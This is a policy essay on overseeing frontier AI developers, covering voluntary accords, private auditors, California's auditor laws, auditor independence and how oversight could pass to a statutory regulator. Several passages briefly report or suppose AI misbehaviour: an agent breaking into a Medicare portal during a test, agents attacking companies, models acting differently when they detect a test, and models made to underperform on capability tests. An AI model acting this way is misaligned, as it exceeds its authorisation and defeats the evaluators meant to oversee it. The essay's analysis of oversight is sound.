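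Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. A developer that never signed has no obligations under it. A signatory whose auditor finds serious problems can still release the model, unless its own board objects. The accord leaves open a later step towards law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Like Hassabis's proposal, it has no date or test for when that should happen.

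On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on the first deadlines, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

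These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has announced its process on time. The order is odd, though, because an auditor hired in December could start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to check. The company also sets those standards itself, which recreates the problem with Google's procedural audits. The first deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators on their premises, but a company without such an arrangement has more to do.

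### The Paris call

The accord places no obligation, even a moral one, on anyone outside six American companies. In November 2026, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a wider declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, with ten AI companies. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Cohere, BetaKit reports. Cohere's signature fits Gomez's explanation that his "cartel" complaint was about who writes the rules and that he accepted the need for them.

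The companies agreed to disclose what their frontier models can do and the risks they pose, and to develop common technical standards. They also promised to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers and shut down their systems when things go wrong. The shutdown promise goes further than anything in the White House Accord, since a company that kept it would lose revenue at short notice. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments, or who would decide that things had gone wrong.

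The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The declaration states no consequence for refusing to sign or for breaking its commitments. But Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU, where the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models whether or not they signed anything in Paris.

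## Private verifiers approved by the state

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no competitor, so a developer that disliked its rules could only refuse to join. In a regulatory market, government would license several private regulators, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them but could choose which. California has passed laws to approve and register private auditors, but no company has to hire one.

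### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal and regulatory systems, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea of state-approved private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, and that the private standards bodies governments turn to have no democratic mandate. At ISO, the international standards organisation, most technical committee members work for companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark see little harm in this for screw threads, but rules on AI bias involve choosing between competing values.

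They would therefore have governments decide what outcome to require, and private regulators work out how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the process might go like this:

1. The government sets a maximum accident rate.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences to regulate carmakers. They have to show that their methods can keep accidents below the maximum.
3. Each carmaker signs a contract with a licensed regulator. One regulator might write ordinary safety rules and send inspectors, while another might use machine learning to spot dangerous driving in data from the cars.
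4. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients. If there are too many, it can suspend the regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

The government could also authorise private regulators to fine their clients. A carmaker that disliked its regulator could switch to another.

### Why competition could help or harm

Competition should improve methods because private regulators must all achieve the same outcome and can win clients only by doing so more cheaply or with less disruption. A regulator that automates a check its rivals do by hand can charge less. Hadfield and Clark doubt that anyone else would invest enough in such tools, because government engineers would have less incentive and support to invent them and AI companies' investments serve corporate goals.

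A private regulator can please its clients by overlooking their faults, since they pay it and can switch to another. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check results and withdraw the licences of regulators that cut corners. Rival regulators would have a reason to report a competitor that was winning clients by cheating. Officials would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They concede that this depends on governments being able and willing to oversee the regulators, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning.

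Checking results works well for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much less well for AI catastrophes. Suppose each client of a careful regulator has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and each client of a lax regulator has a 5% chance. With five clients each, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of a year without accidents and the lax one has a 77% chance, so officials could learn very little from one year's results. Even over ten years, the lax regulator would have an 8% chance of no accidents, and the careful one a 40% chance of at least one.

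Officials could test private regulators instead of waiting for accidents. Hadfield and Clark suggest this for drones, where government testers would try to get past a regulator's protections. For frontier AI, officials could plant flaws in practice models to see whether regulators find them, a method Hassabis's standards body could also use to test its own reviewers. Testing regulators would still take skilled staff, but fewer than if the government examined every developer itself.

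The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem to solve. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. If six developers shared three regulators equally, a regulator that lost one client could lose half its income, so it would have a strong reason to keep both clients happy. It could become less dependent on them by also working for banks or employers that use AI. These markets are larger, so private regulation suits them better than it suits frontier AI.

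### Ball's liability bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea but makes oversight voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would set standards for safety and security. A developer could ask one of them for certification and would then undergo annual audits. The standards would cover the whole company, because models change too often to be a good unit of regulation.

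In exchange, the developer would get a safe harbour from some tort liability. A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages their property, and the victim can sue for compensation. Under Ball's proposal, a victim could not sue a certified developer for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the developer's own agent had broken into the hospital during a test, the hospital could sue the developer as usual. The bargain would therefore not have protected OpenAI after its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

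Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI could set the first standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. About half of the money awarded in tort cases goes to lawyers' fees and other costs. He compares AI to the telephone network, where nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudster's call. But an AI developer has much more control over misuse than a phone company. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor use if it has not released the weights. This control is a good reason to hold developers responsible for careless safeguards.

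Developers would join only if they feared lawsuits enough. Ignoring legal fees and any dislike of uncertainty, certification pays for itself if:

yearly chance of losing a misuse case × damages > yearly cost of certification

A developer with a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion would save an expected $10 million a year by being certified, so it would be worth paying $3 million for certification. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected saving would be only $1 million, and the developer would do better to stay out. The scheme would therefore attract the most developers when victims had the best chance of winning in court, which is also when victims would lose the most from it.

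A full safe harbour would also weaken the incentive to do more than the standard demands, because extra safeguards against misuse would rarely save a certified developer any damages. Ball suggests more limited protection as an alternative. It could stop above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or it could be a rebuttable presumption, meaning that courts would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. He accepts that some companies might then decline to join.

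Ball would try to prevent leniency by penalising companies that choose a lax certifier. If the commission withdrew a private body's licence for negligence, all the body's clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. He admits this is a blunt instrument, intended only for serious misconduct. The commission might be reluctant to use it against a body that had certified most of the leading developers, because doing so would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Developers could then be safer with a popular certifier than with a strict one.

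### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball's political objection to a single government regulator is that too many groups would try to influence it. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others. They could lobby the regulator to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

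This is a good argument against giving a regulator broad powers, but it doesn't show that the regulator should be private. Ball protects his own commission from lobbying by confining it mainly to physical harm and loss of property and denying it broad rulemaking power. A legislature could limit a central regulator in the same way.

He also objects on practical grounds that Congress often fails to fund agencies properly, even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. CAISI's small budget supports his point, but the British government gives AISI about eight times as much, so governments can fund this work if they choose to. Ball's commission would also need public money to catch negligent certifiers.

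Ball expects government to be slow to adopt new technology, including the AI tools that oversight will require. However, he concedes that the American and British institutes have hired able staff. Both institutes have since found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products that the company had missed.

Finally, he argues that companies would sooner trust a neutral private body with their secrets than an agency that might use those secrets against them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI tightly limited what Transluce, a private nonprofit, could see and publish. Several developers, however, gave CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so government testers can evidently earn some trust, at least when they have no power to punish.

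Competition among verifiers is the best part of Ball's case, because nobody yet knows which methods of oversight work. Trying several would reveal more than relying on one, provided someone compares the results.

### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs).

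From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor might check whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, a 2025 state law. A team that only measures what a model can do would probably not have to register.

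AB 1405 also regulates how registered auditors work. They may not audit a company if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not look for a job with a client during an audit. Mondaq, which carries a law firm's summary, adds that they may not evaluate their own earlier work. Nor may they assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months. Each report has to include:

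- the audit's scope, objectives and limitations
- the results and supporting documents
- remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- a signed and dated statement of compliance.

The auditor gives this report to the company it audited, so the public may never see it. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to the state's accountancy board.

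To become an IVO under SB 813, an auditor must show the agency that it is competent to assess AI risks and explain which benchmarks and methods it would use. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each year the IVO must report on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency will write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading applications and poor cybersecurity, among other things.

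SB 813 explicitly does not require any company to hire an IVO or have an audit. When the state designates an IVO, it approves only the auditor, not any AI model. Hadfield and Clark's design also licenses private verifiers, but it requires companies to hire one and sets a required outcome. Under SB 813, officials could remove an IVO for a conflict of interest, but they have no target, such as a maximum accident rate, for judging whether its clients are safe.

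### What fell away from the drafts

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Lawmakers later replaced its text with an AI proposal, so the AI law took somewhat less than the 18.5 months between the bill's introduction and its signing. The earliest AI drafts were close to Ball's bargain, but lawmakers gradually removed most of the legal protection.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | What the bodies do | Effect in a lawsuit |
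|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Attorney general | Certify models and withdraw certificates | Certification is a defence against liability |
| Next draft | Attorney general | The same | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
| Commission draft | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | Carry out their own plans for reducing risk | The presumption is gone |
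| Enacted law | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks and report on their own methods | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Mondaq finds the final wording unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also hurt the company, because if the auditor found a flaw and the company ignored it, a victim's lawyers would want to show the report to the jury. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to be audited, which is a weakness of any voluntary audit that offers so little legal protection.

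The proposed commission would also have given state agencies technical advice on the AI they bought or used. Using an existing agency avoids setting up a new body, but the agency will need experts and money. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of *AB 1405* (2025), the agency said that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Auditors' registration fees will go into a dedicated fund, which the agency can spend only if the legislature agrees. Hadfield and Clark's warning about underfunded oversight therefore applies to California.

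Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of an audit. According to a California Assembly analysis, the definition in a draft of SB 813 included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", whether or not they concerned compliance with state law. That definition would have fitted the work of frontier evaluators better than the enacted one does.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bans them from seeking or accepting such jobs only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company could audit it leniently and apply for a job there once the audit ends. Lawmakers also moved the start of the register from 2027 to 2029.

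### The executive order and the experts' report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to try to recover some of the lost time. He ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and moved the opening of the auditor register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives both May and December for the register, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports December. Auditors can still work without registering until 2029.

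The order also asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend stronger laws by 16 November. Some of the ideas came from SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits and to build an emergency shutdown. CalMatters attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm after AI agents attacked other companies.

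Newsom released the report on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises its main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These two changes would supply most of what California's market lacks, although the standards would cover how companies behave rather than set targets for results. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

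The report recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

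Hadfield was one of the four experts behind the report, and assigning auditors to companies would be a large change from her 2023 design. Auditors would compete for the state's approval and could no longer win work by being lenient. But companies could no longer reward an auditor for a cheaper or less disruptive method. The state would have to do that, by giving more work to auditors that found more problems at a reasonable cost.

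The recommended surcharge on auditors' fees fits less well with the rest of the report. It would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service, but it would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. Unless the state set how much auditing each company needed, companies would have another reason to buy as little as possible.

The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to report more kinds of incident. Broadening the rules may do more than shortening the deadline, because SB 53 covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It might not cover a break-in like the one at Medicare.

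None of these recommendations is law. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign any that pass.

### Where audits would be compulsory

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual audits from 2028 under SB 315, so auditors there will have customers whether or not companies see any benefit in being audited. California's criteria for IVOs should be ready by then, and a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois might look for one that California has approved.

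One audit might also serve both states. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done under substantially similar rules, though Mondaq cautions that acceptance is not automatic and companies would have to check for gaps. Hadfield and Clark hoped for a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which private regulators would hold licences from several governments and adapt their services to each.

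The federal Frontier Act would introduce outside verification nationwide, which could spare developers from having to follow different audit rules in each state. As of September 2026, the committee had not yet voted on it.

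## Who pays the reviewer and how it stays independent

From 2028, Illinois will guarantee auditors some customers, but developers will still choose and pay them. An auditor that reports serious faults may lose its client to a more lenient rival. Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit to an auditor, and a critical report has a 40% chance of driving it away. Reporting serious faults would then cost the auditor an expected $800,000. If officials have a 5% chance of catching a lax audit, and the auditor would then lose $10 million in business, leniency would cost an expected $500,000, so the auditor would do better financially by being lenient.

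Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays a reviewer can affect its judgment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

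A reviewer that takes no fees still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records. According to Jefferson Public Radio, California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Donations cannot solve this problem, because even a well-funded evaluator has little to evaluate without access.

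Individual reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that reviewers who used to work for AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are reviewing.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, less than a proper one should have cost, which suggests that some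 auditors never took all the measurements.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
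- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, who falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, these auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% were above it when re-measured. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report false compliance, which would reduce false reports to roughly 5% of readings. This improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them.

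The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-measurement, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work.

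### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is how the firms that worked under both systems behaved, because it suggests that better incentives can improve existing reviewers. AI evaluators at nonprofits probably care more about their findings than Gujarat's commercial auditors did, so they are less likely to invent results. But a reviewer worried about losing access might soften a conclusion or leave out an awkward subject.

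Gujarat's experience is also a reason not to rely on legal compulsion alone. Audits there were compulsory under both systems, but they became much more honest only after the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing models just for show, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects companies to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law.

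Re-measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy in AI. Travel, sampling and laboratory work for a Gujarat audit cost around $520, and both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way. A second AI team could rerun an automated test cheaply if the developer gave it the same version of the model. But repeating even a limited AI audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Parts of the audit also rest on judgement, because no instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

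Two honest teams may also get different results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons when evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or a group of agents. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a second team could therefore encourage them to stick to standard tests, even when a new test might find a problem.

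The small number of developers makes lenient reviewers even harder to detect. If six developers each had one audit a year and officials repeated a fifth of the audits, they would repeat about one a year, which is too few to distinguish a lenient reviewer from an unlucky one. Officials would learn more by rechecking part of every audit, such as a fifth of the tests and a few of the interviews.

Surprise visits have a close equivalent in AI. Gujarat's plants knew when their regular auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. If an AI model behaves better when it detects a test, a reviewer could check records of its ordinary use without telling the developer in advance which ones.

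### Evaluators' money and staff in 2026

CNBC reported in October 2026 that most AI evaluators are small nonprofits. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, even though it had $71 million in new commitments, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. Some evaluators are businesses, such as Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced $40 million in new funding in August.

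For METR at least, staff may now be scarcer than money. It has six people at Anthropic. Putting six at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, most of its workforce. All six companies are supposed to have hired an outside auditor by 31 December.

Respected evaluators are scarce, which gives them some bargaining power with companies that want a credible review. But a company that mainly wants to meet the deadline could hire a large consulting firm instead. That firm could survive losing one audit, but it might have other business with the same client to protect. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them.

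Evaluators have no settled source of income. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's evaluators because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic thus admits that the present arrangement is unsatisfactory, though nothing obliges it to change it.

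### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees to explain what they are seeing and where to look. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees, citing mishandled information. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports identified neither the information nor the organisation.

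Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

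CNBC reported that Korbak and Balesni both blamed their firings on their contact with evaluators, but their own posts differ somewhat. They wrote that OpenAI gave them this explanation, and neither accepted it. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

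OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, without saying publicly what else had happened. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That does not seem to have happened, since OpenAI included METR in the programme it announced in November.

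Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for firing the three, its employees don't know the reasons, so they can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

### Comparing the remedies

Remedies differ in which kind of dependence they reduce.

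| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | One client's power to withhold a fee | Contributors may influence who gets the money | Rivals must agree on shares and control |
| Levy on computing providers | Developers' control over the budget | Dependence on access | New legislation and slightly dearer computing |
| Assignment by government | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | Lax work that nobody checks | Poor matches and political favouritism |
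| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in the hope of a job | Dependence on fees and access | Fewer people available to do reviews |
| Publication rights | Suppression of findings | Self-censorship | Greater risk to trade secrets and security |
| Protection for staff | Fear of speaking to evaluators | Problems that staff don't know about | Real leaks become harder to punish |
| Checks on the checkers | Careless or dishonest reviews | Developers' control over access | Skilled staff must repeat some of the work |

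Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. She fears that AI companies could otherwise shop for a favourable audit, as bond sellers shopped for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A pool protects evaluators only if contributors can't easily leave. If three companies each paid a third and one left after a harsh report, the other two would have to pay 50% more or cut the budget. Companies could reduce this risk by committing money several years ahead.

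Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because it insured the boilers, the association could lose money if an inspection was careless. A pooled fund that only paid for AI reviews would lose no money when a reviewer missed a fault, so it would need another reason to insist on good work.

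Thomas would fund his proposed self-regulatory organisation through a charge on companies that supply computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget, and users of foreign models on American computers would contribute too. He wants the law to set a minimum and maximum charge as a share of computing spending. A 0.1% charge would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of spending, enough to pay about 100 engineers at the $1 million a year Thomas uses as a benchmark. Google both supplies computing power and develops frontier models, so the funders would not be completely separate from the developers, but a legal minimum would stop Google from withholding its share.

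**Choosing the reviewer.** Assigning reviewers to developers has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is for Gujarat's package as a whole. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor that the client could not dismiss would no longer risk the $800,000 by being honest. Officials would have to draw from a list of reviewers qualified for each job, so that random assignment did not send experts on deception to review biological safeguards. Officials could also favour reviewers who suited the government politically, but a random draw and published rules for joining the list would make this harder. Reviewers would still need a legal right of access, since a developer could otherwise refuse to admit anyone it had not chosen.

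Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who leave AI companies to become auditors and for auditors who join AI companies. The ban in California's AB 1405 ends with the audit. A longer ban would do more to discourage leniency but might put off the experienced people evaluators need most. An easier first step would be to require reviewers to disclose their shares and past employers, and to bar them from reviewing companies in which they have a stake.

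In a letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators ask companies to use evaluators with full editorial control. A reviewer with that control could report a fault over the company's objections, but might still hold back for fear of not being invited again. The signatories also suggest admitting several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. A group that left out a serious fault would then risk embarrassment if another reported it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement across the industry, so that a company could not choose the reviewer that accepted the tightest restrictions.

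A company can protect staff who talk to evaluators without settling who was right about the OpenAI dismissals. It could tell employees in writing what they may share with each evaluator and name someone who can answer questions quickly. If it later fired an employee over such contact, it could give written reasons and let an independent person examine the evidence in confidence. These steps would do little to help an employee who had leaked secrets, but they would make clear to other employees what they may share.

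Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They model it on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since Congress ended the profession's self-regulation in 2002. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw certificates, but its review of audit reports was mostly a formality. An AI overseer would therefore have to repeat some of the reviewers' tests. If this raised the chance of catching a lax audit from 5% to 20%, the expected cost of leniency in the earlier example would rise from $500,000 to $2 million, well above the cost of honesty. The overseer would need the same access to models and records as the original reviewer, and developers could refuse that access under the voluntary arrangements of 2026.

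## How interim review could pass to a statutory regulator

A statute could give a public regulator the right to see models and act on what reviewers find, so developers could no longer refuse access. The handover could be full, with the regulator running the tests itself, or partial, with the existing reviewers still testing and the regulator making the decisions.

### What has to move

A regulator cannot inherit a reviewer's contracts, so its legal authority has to come from a legislature. METR's agreement to work inside Anthropic, for example, gives no rights to anyone else. Lawmakers can also grant too little authority, since a regulator that has access to models but no power to halt them could not stop a dangerous release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists access and the power to halt as separate gaps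 in UK law.

An interim reviewer's test methods may not carry over to a statutory regulator. A voluntary reviewer can rely on judgement, but a regulator that blocks a product may have to defend its test in court. The company would ask how often the test is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that frontier tests carry uncertainty that nobody reports. The regulator could take over only part of the method. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) gives the example of stress tests for US banks, which used to devise their own economic scenarios. Under a 2010 law the Federal Reserve sets the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the losses.

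A reviewer may be unable to give a regulator confidential data because it promised the developer not to share it with anyone. Contracts signed now could allow for a later transfer. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and that its findings could be national security secrets. If the government classified them, reviewers without security clearance might lose access to their own results.

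Staff may not move into government when the work does. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn the $1 million a year he budgets for an AI engineer. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector.

METR's donations are unlikely to move to the regulator, since people who donate to METR because it is independent have little reason to pay for a government agency. The legislature would need to have a levy or tax funding in place before the handover. Nguyen and colleagues propose using money from neutral sources to define "safe" and industry money to buy shared testing equipment.

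A partial handover avoids most of these losses because only the authority passes to the regulator. The regulator still needs enough experts of its own to notice when a reviewer is wrong.

### Four possible triggers

Hassabis would make review compulsory once it had proved itself. Lawmakers could instead tie the handover to a date, a capability or an incident.

| Trigger | Who decides | How people could game it | If nobody acts |
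|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The legislature, when it passes the law | Companies lobby for a postponement, or hurry models out beforehand | The rule takes effect, perhaps before the tests are ready |
| Demonstrated test quality | An agency or panel that scores the reviewers | Companies keep asking for more evidence; reviewers practise on easy cases | Review stays voluntary |
| Capability threshold | A technical body that measures models | Developers make a model underperform, or avoid running the test | Models cross the threshold and review stays voluntary |
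| Serious incident | Legislators, or an agency applying a definition in the law | Companies report late or play down the harm | Attention fades and review stays voluntary |

A fixed date is the only trigger for the handover that requires no further decision. But a legislature can postpone it, as the EU did for high-risk systems six days before their duties were due to begin. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation to postpone by writing a simpler fallback test into the law, for use if the preferred test is late.

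If reviewers must pass a quality test before they gain power, they will have shown they can use it well, but the test needs many trials. Suppose reviewers must show that they find more than 80% of the flaws planted in practice models, and lawmakers want at most a 5% chance of passing a team whose true detection rate is 80% or lower. With 22 planted flaws, a team could miss at most one and still pass. A team with a true detection rate of 90% would pass about a third of the time. With 100 flaws, a team could miss 13, and the 90% team would pass about 88% of the time. These figures assume that the flaws are independent and equally hard to find. For the larger test, someone would have to prepare 100 realistic flaws and keep them secret.

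Capability thresholds need precise wording. Ayobami criticises terms such as "significant uplift", which appears in Meta's safety framework, because two companies could classify similar models differently. He would define each level by what a model can do, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. That is clearer, but a regulator needs access to an unreleased model to tell whether it has crossed a threshold, and crossing the threshold is supposed to give the regulator that access, among other powers.

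An incident creates public support for action, but only after someone has been harmed, and news of it may come late. Australians waited 97 days to hear about the Medicare breach. It also matters whether the law requires actual harm or only foreseeable harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model if officials could foresee it soon causing damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury to over 50 people. A law that required actual damage on that scale would not yet have applied in November 2026, because no disclosed incident had come close.

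The safest combination is a fixed handover date that the other triggers can bring forward. A company could then delay the handover only by persuading the legislature to change the law.

### Legal devices

Once lawmakers have chosen a trigger, they can give private rules legal force in several ways. One is agency approval. FINRA's rules, for example, need approval from the SEC. This works badly if the agency lacks the expertise to assess the rules.

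A law can also refer to a private standard, for example by requiring developers to pass "version 3" of a cyber test. The reference goes out of date when version 4 appears. Referring to whichever version is current solves this, but lets a private body change the law by itself. US federal agencies can normally incorporate only the edition they have approved. If Hassabis's testing body updated its tests every quarter, an agency would have to approve four editions a year to keep up.

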